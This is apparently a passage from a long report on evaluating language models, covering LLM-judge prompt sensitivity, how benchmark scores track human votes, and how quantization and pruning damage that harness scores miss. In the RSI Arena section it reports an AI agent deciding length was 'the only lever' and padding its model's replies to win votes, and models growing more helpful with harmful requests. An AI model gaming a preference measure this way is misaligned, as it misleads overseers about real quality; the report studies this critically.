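The coherence ratings were the least stable, partly because a judge can be inconsistent in more ways on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. They had decided that a drop of less than two points would not matter in practice. After they accounted for similarity between judges from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factual correctness were clearly above that threshold.

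Unlike these judges, Hua and colleagues' judge had an answer key, which makes the job easier. A second judge, GPT-4o mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge. But they kept the judge's instruction essentially fixed, so they did not test whether rewording it would change the models' ranking.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ranked four models using five versions of the LLM judge's prompt. When the judge rated answers to factual questions against reference answers, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged only 0.18. On one set of everyday conversations it was 1.00, so the order never changed.

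The first figure is worrying, because marking against a reference is what a judge should do best. But four models form only six pairs, so reversing one lowers tau by a third. Each ranking also used only 100 examples, and the models may have been nearly tied. The judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, whereas Hua and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether an answer matched. It would be reasonable to trust a judge to make yes-or-no decisions with an answer key, and to check a second wording before relying on a small difference between models.

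### Averaging over several templates

A researcher can make a ranking depend less on one template by running several and averaging the scores. Suppose that one model is truly d points better than another, and that changing the template moves each model's score independently, with a standard deviation of s points. If these movements follow a bell curve, the chance that the average of k templates puts the better model first is:

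```
P(correct order) = Φ( d ÷ (s × √(2 ÷ k)) )
```

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the true gap between two models is two points and the standard deviation is two points, the ranking is correct about 76% of the time with one template, 94% with five, and 99% with 12.

Testing more templates takes more compute. The increase is manageable for letter scoring, since 12 templates need about 12 passes through the model per MMLU question, far fewer than one long written answer needs. It is harder to justify for written answers. According to *The Wording Effect* (2026), methods that combine several outputs take 5 to 40 times as much compute as generating a single output.

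Using all five judge prompts costs five times as much as using one, so Subasic and colleagues trained a small model to predict when the first verdict would differ from the majority, and asked for more verdicts only in those cases. This cost about twice as much as a single prompt and reproduced 86% of the full method's decisions. Averaging all five verdicts also raised the correlation with human ratings, from between 0.42 and 0.49 on three datasets to about 0.54. They did not compare this with sampling several verdicts from one prompt, so some of the improvement may come from averaging more verdicts rather than from varying the wording.

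Averaging scores across templates doesn't correct for templates that make the scoring method fail. When Hua and colleagues repeated their comparison with two older models, Llama 2 7B averaged 37% across the paraphrased prompts when scored by log-likelihood and 56% when a judge scored its answers. Mistral 7B averaged 61% and 63%. Llama therefore trailed Mistral by 24 points under log-likelihood scoring, but by only 7 under the judge.

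Alzahrani and colleagues suggest changing the scoring instead. They prefer to list the options in the prompt but score each option's full text rather than its letter. This reduced the models' bias towards particular letters, though they concede that the resulting rankings are still not fully robust.

Another idea is to let developers choose the template that suits their own model. This would reward whoever searched hardest, although Sadrieh's result on best templates might seem to support it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Contributors to that leaderboard can already specify their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults noticeably changed the rankings.

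Researchers would therefore have to fix a shared set of templates in advance, much as they now share the harness's defaults. They could then report how often each model came out ahead as well as its average score. With five templates, for example, the choice of default hardly matters if one model leads by a point on all of them, but it largely determines the winner if that model leads on three and trails on two.

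## Whether benchmark scores agree with people's preferences in conversation

A model can pick the right option under every template and still write replies that people dislike. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether benchmark scores correlate with people's preferences. They used four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 160 benchmark scores and 55 scores based on people's ratings of its replies in different kinds of conversation.

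The conversations covered factual questions, recipes, writing, code, career advice and much else. In one, the user wants a friendlier way to tell someone to stop parking in their space. The study had 11,291 samples with a single question and reply, and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. For each pair, at least three of the 2,104 paid annotators compared a Llama conversation with one from GPT-3.5 and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The human scores therefore measure how each Llama model compares with GPT-3.5 and don't show how often people were satisfied with it.

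Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores. HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and several MMLU subjects had among the strongest correlations, while other multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA, COPA and SIQA, had weak correlations or none.

Some kinds of conversation didn't fit the pattern. Scores for safety, and for conversations that try to draw the model into dishonesty or harm, fell as most benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to draw into such behavior, or that the safety measures may be poor. Scores for help with language, such as grammar and slang, were unrelated to most benchmark scores. So were scores for open question answering, which is odd because some of the benchmarks test it.

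They also fitted a linear formula to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's human scores from its benchmark scores, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. Most predictions were close to the actual scores. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can be fast, cheap substitutes for human evaluation, but warn that the small number of models may limit how far the result generalises.

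### Four sizes of one model

That warning should carry more weight than the conclusion, because the four models come from one developer and differ mainly in size. Any two measures that rise with model size will rank them identically. Even download size, which doesn't measure conversational ability, would have had a perfect rank correlation with every human score that rose at each step.

Four models also give very noisy correlations. If two measures are unrelated and follow a bell curve, a correlation calculated from four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between -1 and 1, so one in ten will be above 0.8 by chance. The study has 8,800 correlations, one for each pairing of a benchmark with a human score. They all come from the same four models, so they provide much less evidence than 8,800 independent correlations would.

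Schaeffer and colleagues looked for structure in the table of correlations by breaking it into separate patterns. The number of patterns needed to rebuild such a table is the number of its non-zero singular values. They found three, and interpreted them as a general ability plus subtler dimensions for matters such as safety and context. However, three is the most there could be. A correlation uses each model's distance from the average, and four distances from an average always add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. In matrix form, with one row of four centred and scaled scores per measure:

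```
C = A Bᵀ,  where A is 160 × 4 and B is 55 × 4
every row of A and B adds up to 0, so rank(C) ≤ 3
```

Random numbers in place of the scores would also have produced three patterns. The individual patterns may still be meaningful, but their number only reflects how many models were in the study.

The prediction has a similar weakness. The formula had about 150 benchmark scores to weight and only three models to fit, so infinitely many sets of weights would have matched those three perfectly. It could still predict the fourth model well if nearly everything measured rises with model size, because the prediction for a 13-billion-parameter model would then usually fall between the results for the 7- and 34-billion models, whichever weights the formula uses. Leaving out the smallest or largest model is a harder test, because the formula has to predict beyond the sizes it was fitted to. The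 paper does not report the natural comparison, a prediction from the number of parameters alone.

The plots of predicted against actual scores also combine many kinds of conversation. If all four Llama models do better against GPT-3.5 at, say, recommendations than at code, then many predictions would be close to the actual scores even if each model's score on each kind of conversation were predicted simply by averaging the other three models' scores on it.

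The benchmark scores did not come from lm-eval's default settings either. Schaeffer and colleagues followed the procedures in Meta's Llama 2 paper, with five solved examples for MMLU and none for ARC, PIQA or WinoGrande. Their list of settings has a question mark for HellaSwag.

The study shows that, within one family, larger models usually did better both on tests and with people. The exceptions are also useful, because a developer who watched only the benchmarks would have missed the fall in safety ratings. But someone choosing between a Llama and a Qwen of the same size needs evidence from models that differ in ways other than size.

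### Models from different developers

Most such evidence uses Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. A visitor to the site types a question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". By 2025 the site had compared 230 models in about 3.87 million votes, according to *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025). It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players:

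```
P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))
```

That study rates GPT-3.5 at 1,224 and a version of GPT-4 at 1,314. With a 90-point gap, people should prefer that version of GPT-4 about 63% of the time.

*Project MPG* (2024) reported a rank correlation of 0.85 between MMLU scores and Arena ratings, apparently across 12 models, judging by its significance figures. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.44 between English HellaSwag scores and Arena ratings across 17 models, using prompts that included solved examples.

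*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models from many developers. The models' average scores on tests from Hugging Face's second leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Arena's English ranking. Of these studies, this one comes closest to using lm-eval scores, because that leaderboard ran on the harness, though with its own settings. In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), 31 models wrote answers to ARC, MMLU and a set of graduate-level questions. For the GPT and open models in that group, ARC accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with Arena rankings.

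| Study | Models | Test | Rank correlation with Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Project MPG* | 12 | MMLU | 0.85 |
| Pombal and colleagues | 22 | Average of leaderboard tests | 0.83 |
| *Check The Scoreboard* | GPT and open models, out of 31 | ARC, written answers | 0.79 |
| *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* | 17 | HellaSwag in English | 0.44 |

Model size alone is less likely to explain these figures than the Llama 2 figures, because these models also differ in age, training data and developer. The figures are good evidence that a benchmark average gives a rough idea of which models people will like, but none of them comes from zero-shot lm-eval scores with default prompts.

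A correlation of 0.83 still leaves a fair number of mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' study, the leaderboard average matched the voters' preference on 83% of pairs of models, even though the pairs included easy ones, such as a Llama with 1 billion parameters against a Qwen with 72 billion.

Agreement also depends on how the tests are combined. When Pombal and colleagues ranked the models on each test and averaged the ranks instead of the scores, agreement rose to 89% of pairs. Averaging raw scores gives more weight to tests on which models' scores differ widely, and those may not be the tests that best reflect what people want.

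The best single test was IFEval, which checks whether a written reply follows instructions such as a word limit. It agreed with voters on 85% of pairs, slightly more than the average of all the tests. MMLU-Pro agreed on 82%, and the science questions in GPQA on 73%. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a similar pattern with 13 models. Scores on school maths problems with written answers tracked Arena ratings closely, while GPQA scores did so only weakly. GPQA may have been too hard for many of these models, which would leave much of their order to chance.

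HellaSwag has the least consistent record. Its correlation with Arena ratings in the 2024 study was 0.44 in English, but 0.68 in French, 0.76 in German and 0.86 in Polish, possibly because most models scored near the top of the English test, while translation left more room for differences. Yet when Pombal and colleagues compared 12 models using the Arena's French ranking, French HellaSwag put 59% of model pairs in the same order as voters did, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few models. French ARC and MMLU did better, at 74% and 76%.

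### Models of similar strength

The earlier algebra about general ability suggests that correlations with votes should be weaker among models of similar strength. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) gives a clear example, although it doesn't use a conventional benchmark. It scores each model by how consistently that model judges contests between other models. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena ratings across all the models, but only about 0.75 within the weak and middle groups and 0.12 within the strongest group.

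A simpler problem with ARC is that most models get similar scores. In *Check The Scoreboard*, 23 of the 31 models scored between 95.2% and 98.1%. The sample had 1,000 questions, so each of these scores has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and many of the differences between them could be chance. The correlation of 0.79 is probably due largely to older, weaker models such as Command R7B, which scored 80%.

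In the same study, the researchers told models when their answers were wrong and let them try again, giving more credit for fewer attempts. This raised the correlation with Arena rankings from 0.79 to 0.86. They think this is because people prefer models that respond well to correction. The new score may also correlate better because it measures more than knowledge of school science, which nearly all the models have. But the gain is small for a group of this size, and log-likelihood scoring doesn't allow a second attempt.

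*LivingArena* (2026), which mainly describes a contest in which models probe each other's knowledge, also lists public MMLU-Pro scores and Arena ratings from June 2026. Four leading models appear in both lists:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 1471 |

The top three models on the test rank in the opposite order on the Arena. As with Llama 2, four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the MMLU-Pro scores come from public sources that may have used different procedures. The disagreement is also small, since by the formula above, a 24-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that people would prefer Opus 4.6 about 53% of the time. The three models are close on both measures, so someone who chose the lowest-rated of them would lose little by the voters'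 standards.

### One base model, ten ways of training it

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of size by comparing models of the same size. To test whether AI agents can train other models, Huang and colleagues gave ten agents the same NVIDIA base model with 30 billion parameters and told each one to make it as strong as it could, using whatever training data and methods it chose. They then tested the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and had people compare the models' replies without knowing which model wrote them.

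For 12 of the benchmarks, they measured how far each model had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own chat version:

```
progress = 100 × (model − base) ÷ (NVIDIA chat version − base)
```

They compared the median across the 12 with people's ratings, which were adjusted for the length and formatting of replies. The rank correlation was 0.72, which means that about three-quarters of the pairs were in the same order on both measures. This is better evidence than the Llama 2 study, because a larger model could not score higher on both measures just by being larger.

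In a second round, each agent got the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. The correlation then fell to 0.30. With ten models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.65, so the second round isn't clear evidence of a link, but it doesn't rule one out.

The changes between rounds are more relevant to a developer who uses a benchmark to decide whether new training helped. The correlation between changes in benchmark scores and changes in voters' ratings was -0.19, so models that gained on the benchmarks were no more likely to gain with voters. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose 172 points in voters' ratings, relative to NVIDIA's chat version, but only 4 points on the benchmarks. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters and lost 18 on the benchmarks. Most of the benchmark changes were small, which makes any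 relationship hard to detect, but the large gains with voters did not appear in the benchmark scores.

Part of the disagreement came from a marking problem like those described earlier. Many of the MiniMax-trained model's GPQA answers no longer ended with the line that the scoring program reads. Marking problems can also make agreement look better than it is. In the first round, GPQA scores correlated at 0.77 with ratings before the adjustment for style. Two of the three models that people rated lowest scored 2.3% and 10.3% on GPQA, well below guessing, mostly because their answers lacked the final line. Some of that correlation may therefore reflect how often models failed to finish answers properly, which would also annoy users, rather than how much science they knew.

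The correlation with voters' ratings varied widely between tests. Two benchmarks in which an LLM judge rates replies to chat requests had first-round correlations of 0.95 and 0.85 with the unadjusted ratings. Two sets of competition maths problems had correlations of 0.10 and -0.30. The model with the best score on one of the maths tests ranked eighth of ten among voters, partly because it reasoned for so long that it sometimes ran out of room to reply.

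All these tests used written answers and each model's own chat template, so the study doesn't show how log-likelihood scores would have compared. It does show that even scores from tests closer to ordinary use can fail to match people's preferences when models share a base and differ only in later training.

### What votes measure

When a benchmark and voters disagree, the cause may be the voters' preference for longer, more heavily formatted replies rather than a fault in the benchmark. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer reply won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the two replies were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Lists and bold text also helped replies win.

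Researchers can adjust for this by adding terms for style to the formula behind the ratings:

```
log-odds that people prefer A = ln 10 × (rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400
                                + effect of length + effect of formatting
```

The adjustment can change which model ranks higher. People rated NVIDIA's chat version above the best agent-trained model before the adjustment, by 1,182 to 1,161, but the two were nearly level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095.

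Adjusting for style doesn't separate padding from substance, though. The DeepSeek-trained model came last in the first round, when its replies had a median length of 61 tokens, or about three sentences. It did far better in the second round, when the median was 508 tokens. Some of the extra text probably answered people's questions more fully, and an adjustment that treats all length as style would remove credit for that. The estimated effect of length also more than doubled between the rounds, while the effect of bold text disappeared, so an adjustment that suits one group of voters may be wrong for the next.

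Once developers know what wins votes, they can train for it. One of the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment studied its feedback, concluded that length was "the only lever", and changed its model to write more. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which both people and LLM judges preferred longer answers. This shared preference may be one reason the LLM-judged benchmarks agreed so well with the votes.

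Preferences also differ between groups of voters. *Copilot Arena* (2025) collected votes from programmers on pairs of code suggestions from ten models. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's general ranking, 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, and 0.1 or less with most fixed tests. These correlations have wide margins of error because they cover only ten models, so the true correlation with the tests could still be moderate. But if two groups don't agree closely about which models are best, no single test score can predict both groups' preferences very well.

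Most voters aren't experts in what they ask about either. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between medical multiple-choice scores and Arena ratings, which was much stronger among larger models than smaller ones. The paper suggests that people without medical training may reward a fluent, well-organised reply even if it is medically imprecise. If so, a high correlation with votes would show that strong models write well, but not that they give safe advice about a drug.

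Companies can also influence which results the public sees. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises an investigation of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. They also found that the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data to learn from.

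Picking the best of several results inflates a rating even if no version is better than the others. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and the error from luck in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. In LivingArena's list from June 2026, the first and last of six leading models were only 27 points apart. New votes after release would remove this kind of luck, but not an advantage from tuning a model to the site's voters.

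Voters can also miss harm. The agents in *RSI Arena* had no instructions to make their models safe. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points with voters while its score on a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. In the Llama 2 study, by contrast, the decline was visible because annotators rated safety conversations separately. An overall rating would have mixed those conversations with thousands of ordinary ones.

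Even an honest vote on an ordinary question is cast before the voter has acted on the answer. Someone who asks how long to boil dried beans will vote after reading the two replies but before cooking, so the vote can't reflect how the beans turn out. A study of people carrying out tasks with a model could take such results into account.

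## Whether harness scores reveal the damage done by compression

Engineers also use harness scores to check whether compression has made a model worse. This should be easier than ranking different models, since the test is the same before and after.

Developers usually publish a model's weights with 16 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Some methods also round the intermediate numbers the model calculates as it runs.

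Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, often half of them. One method, Wanda, removes small weights that multiply weak signals. Another, SparseGPT, looks for the weights whose removal least changes each layer's output on sample text.

In *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, 4-bit quantization reduced Llama-3.1-8B from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. Pruning half the weights regardless of position saved no space and raised speed by only 2%. Zeroing two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit, made the model about 70% faster but usually did more damage.

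According to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), developers of compression methods usually cite almost unchanged accuracy on tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC as evidence that little was lost. Von Rad and colleagues say that much compression research relies on such tests and on perplexity. They suspect that the scores hold up so well partly because researchers have in effect been selecting the methods that preserve them.

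### Changed answers behind a steady score

Suppose that a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. After compression, 60 of its right answers turn wrong and 55 of its wrong answers turn right. It now gets 695 right, so its accuracy has fallen only from 70.0% to 69.5%, but many more results have changed:

```
change in accuracy = (55 − 60) ÷ 1,000 = −0.5 points
changed results    = (55 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 11.5%
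```

Dutta and colleagues call these changed results "flips". They used lm-eval to test five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, before and after several kinds of quantization. MMLU had five solved examples in the prompt, but the other multiple-choice tests were zero-shot. These are the zero-shot results for two of the models after 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, a popular program:

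| Test | Llama 2 7B, change in accuracy (points) | Llama 2 7B, flips | Llama 2 70B, change in accuracy (points) | Llama 2 70B, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.00 | 6.09% | -0.60 | 3.75% |
| HellaSwag | -1.06 | 4.63% | -0.84 | 2.80% |
| ARC-Easy | -1.13 | 7.62% | -1.05 | 5.18% |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.68 | 9.22% | -0.93 | 5.03% |
| WinoGrande | +0.47 | 10.26% | 0.00 | 5.84% |

The larger model's WinoGrande score didn't change, although about one result in 17 did. On school maths problems that required written answers, the same kind of quantization flipped 18% of Llama 2 70B's results while raising its score by about a point.

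Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can become right in only one. This happens because the wrong answers tended to be closer decisions. On MMLU, the gap between the probabilities of Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantization shifts the probabilities a little, which is more likely to change the answer when the gap is small. The 4-bit version changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. The paper's figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the second choice was often correct.

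This also means that many flips are changes to answers that were almost guesses. They show that the compressed model behaves differently, but not that it is worse, since an improved model would produce flips too. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visibly worse work. The warning matters most to someone who has already checked the original model's answers to particular questions, because the compressed model answers some of those questions differently.

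Flips can also come from the software that runs the model. Verma found that changing only the component that computes attention, a step in the model's calculations, altered the text a model wrote on 39 to 55% of prompts. Dutta and colleagues ran one of their quantization methods, SmoothQuant, in different software from the rest, so some of its flips may not come from rounding. The other methods ran in the same software as the original models. One of them, an 8-bit version that rounds only the weights, flipped at most 1.4% of results on any multiple-choice test, so causes other than rounding explain little of the 4-bit figures.

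To see whether replies also got worse, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before quantization and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterward, depending on the method. Even the 8-bit version that flipped only 0.26% of MMLU results lost 0.2 points. Yi-34B fell from 7.39 to between 7.05 and 7.34, but two quantized versions of Llama 2 13B gained about 0.3 points. The researchers attributed gains like these to noise in GPT-4's marking, which could also account for some of the losses.

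The losses of 0.4 points or more on the 70-billion-parameter model are harder to dismiss, and Dutta and colleagues' reading of the replies supports them. When told to list only books published after 1980, for example, the 4-bit version included some from 1954. They published ten such cases out of about 30 and acknowledge that their reading was subjective. The study is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its harness scores stay steady, but weaker evidence that ordinary users would get worse replies, and the models are now old.

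### The smallest loss a test can detect

A steady score may also mean that the test was too small to show a loss. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) gives a rule for planning such comparisons:

```
detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of results that change ÷ number of questions)
```

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The first row below is the paper's own example, and the others apply the same rule:

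| Questions | Results that change | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 (the invented example) | 11.5% | 3.0 points |
| 164 (HumanEval, a programming test) | 10% | 6.9 points |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.6 points |

In the invented example, the observed drop of half a point is compatible with anything from a true loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.6. Reliably detecting a one-point loss would require about 7,800 questions if 10% of results changed.

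The rule assumes that the engineer compares the two versions question by question. The standard errors that lm-eval prints beside its scores don't account for this pairing. Treating the two scores in the example as coming from unrelated sets of questions would raise the smallest detectable difference from 3.0 to 5.7 points. Counting flips is useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because the count shows how precise the comparison is.

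Zhuang and colleagues quantized four models to 4 bits and ran them on 500 questions from each of four tests. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points in the worst of the 16 cases, and in the others it fell by less than 1.5 points or didn't fall. All the changes are below the four-point threshold, so the results could reflect either harmless quantization or a small loss in every case. The researchers hadn't kept the results for individual questions, so they had to assume that 10% of those results changed.

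They also found that switching between three MMLU templates changed a model's score by 2 to 10 points. With only 50 questions, one answer is worth two points, so these figures are rough. But a difference in template could easily hide the effect of quantization or be mistaken for it.

Adding questions to a test doesn't help reveal the damage if compression mainly harms an ability the test doesn't measure, such as writing an answer instead of choosing one.

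### Answers a model can pick but no longer write

The most direct evidence of this comes from *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which asked the same questions in both forms before and after pruning. The main experiment used Wanda to prune half the weights of Qwen3-8B. The questions came from TyDiQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, with 200 in each of nine languages.

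In the open form, the model read the passage and the question and had to answer in a few words. In the multiple-choice form, the researchers compared the log-likelihoods of four options, the correct answer and three taken from other questions in the same language. They kept the questions that the original model got right in both forms, then counted how many of these the pruned model still got right in the multiple-choice form but not in the open form.

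| Model and questions | Still picked, no longer written |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Bengali | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, Swahili | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arabic | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, all nine languages | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, a second set of questions (XQuAD) | 32% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TyDiQA | 39% |
| Phi-3-mini, TyDiQA | 50% |

Accuracy on all the questions is a useful check, because questions that a model originally got right can only reveal losses. In a subset of 900 questions, Qwen's written accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Wen and colleagues calculated each fall as a share of the accuracy that could be lost in that format. The average share was 21% for written answers, 10% when the model saw the options before writing its choice, and 5% for log-likelihood scoring.

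Easy wrong options don't explain the difference. When the researchers replaced them with options spelled more like the correct answer, the share of answers that the model could pick but not write fell only from 27.2% to 26.5%. Showing the model a list of options didn't help it write the correct answer unless the list included that answer.

The pruned model often came close to writing the right answer. When it could still pick the answer, that answer's first token typically ranked third or fourth among the possible next tokens. When the model wrote ten replies with some randomness, at least one contained the correct answer for 56.3% of questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. This suggests much of the information survived. However, someone who asks once gets only one reply, and even with ten they would have no easy way to tell which is right.

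Some of the lost answers may not have been wrong. The marking program checked whether the reply contained the reference answer. In the paper's example, the original model correctly said that the Azores were discovered around 1427. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which is vaguer but still true, and the program marked it wrong.

Adding one solved example to the prompt also removed most of the loss on written answers in several languages. The gap between the original and pruned models shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example may have helped the model find the answer or just shown it what kind of answer the program accepted. The headline percentages probably overstate how often a user would get a false answer, though users would still notice some of the change in wording.

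Model size also affects whether multiple-choice scores reveal the damage from pruning. After pruning, the Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters kept most of their multiple-choice accuracy while their written answers got worse. The smaller Qwen3 models lost at least as much on multiple choice as on written answers, so their multiple-choice scores did reveal the damage. Phi-3-mini is an exception, a small model with a large gap between the two losses.

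This is strong evidence that log-likelihood scores can miss damage from heavy pruning, but Wen and her co-authors used their own scoring code, not lm-eval, and did not test quantization. Pruning did the least damage in English, the language of the default ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU tests. The warning therefore applies most to people who prune a model, check it on English tests and then offer it to speakers of other languages.

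An older study, *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023), found a similar difference in English when the model had to recall facts without a passage. It tested pruned versions of Vicuna, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and counted a drop of more than 5% as a failure. On trivia questions with written answers, every pruning method failed once it had removed 30 to 35% of the weights. MMLU scores began to fall at roughly the same point but less steeply, so they reflected the damage but understated it. Perplexity hardly changed until pruning had removed about half the weights.

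Pruning harmed some kinds of written output less than others. When the prompt included relevant documents, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna stayed within 5% of its original accuracy on trivia questions even with about half its weights removed. Pruned models also summarised news articles well, though less well when the articles were long. Engineers could therefore prune a model more heavily if it will extract answers from supplied documents than if it has to recall facts without them.

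### Damage outside the usual tests

Von Rad and colleagues compared several abilities before and after compression. They expressed each score as a percentage of the original model's score, so 100 means no loss:

| Model and compression | Knowledge | Languages and bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit (AWQ) | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit (GPTQ) | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
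| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit (AWQ) | 99.0 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half pruned (Wanda) | 90.4 | 92.9 | 79.2 | 84.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ are two common ways of choosing how to round the weights. The knowledge column averages MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, so it resembles the harness averages that compression papers report. It is higher in every row than the reasoning column, which covers two sets of maths problems and one set of hard science questions.

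Part of that difference comes from guessing. The pruned Llama's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is 66% of the original. But random guessing would score about 25% on this multiple-choice test, and the pruned model kept only 43% of its margin above that. Its score on school maths problems, where guessing is useless, fell to 25% of the original. Even after that adjustment for guessing, the MMLU score understates the damage, but its 21-point fall is a clear warning.

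The quantized Llama is more worrying because its knowledge scores show almost none of the damage. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, its score fell from 30.2% to 22.0% with AWQ and 19.8% with GPTQ. These falls are too large to be chance, since the smallest detectable difference on 500 questions would be 5.6 points even if a fifth of the results changed. Qwen lost only about three points on the same problems, so 4-bit models do not all lose as much as Llama did.

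Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. A simple model shows how. If a task has 20 steps, and one mistake at any step ruins it, the chance of success is:

```
99% per step: 0.99²⁰ = 0.82
98% per step: 0.98²⁰ = 0.67
```

A test of 1,000 single-step questions would probably miss a loss of one point per step, but that becomes a loss of 15 points on the whole task. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so this is a rough guide at best.

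Tests of AI agents have found losses that fit this explanation. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4-bit quantization reduced performance by 1 to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10 to 15% on tests it labels "real-world applications". That label overstates how closely the tests resemble real use, since they include simulated science experiments and text adventure games. Each test also had only 20 to 90 scenarios, too few to measure a loss of this size precisely.

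The text used during pruning also affects which abilities survive. Wanda and SparseGPT run the model on sample text, by default general web text, to estimate which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues used maths and science questions instead, a pruned Llama's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 36.9% to 55%, and its knowledge scores held up. Some of the new samples came from the same dataset as the maths test, so some of the gain may not extend to other reasoning. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models.

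Safety needs a separate check. The GPTQ version of Llama kept 99.9% of the original model's knowledge score but only 84.4% of its safety score, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get round its rules and refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The version pruned with Wanda kept all of the safety score but lost most of the reasoning score. Across 17 compressed versions of the two models, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was -0.04. The correlations of fairness and privacy with performance were 0.36 and 0.33. Neither is clearly different from zero, but 17 versions are too few to rule out a moderate link.

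Tests of written answers can also miss damage, including damage that a multiple-choice test detects. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. After they zeroed two of every four weights, the model's accuracy at picking the true option fell from 40.4% to 28.5%, but its written answers scored better than before because the automatic measure rewarded similarity to reference answers more than truth.

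### Where mild quantization does little harm

Few people need to prune half of a model, and the evidence is more reassuring for the many who just want a 4-bit version that fits on their machine. Ning and colleagues tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models, partly through lm-eval. The next table gives scores before and after 4-bit AWQ quantization on three tests that require written output: instruction following (IFEval), school maths (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

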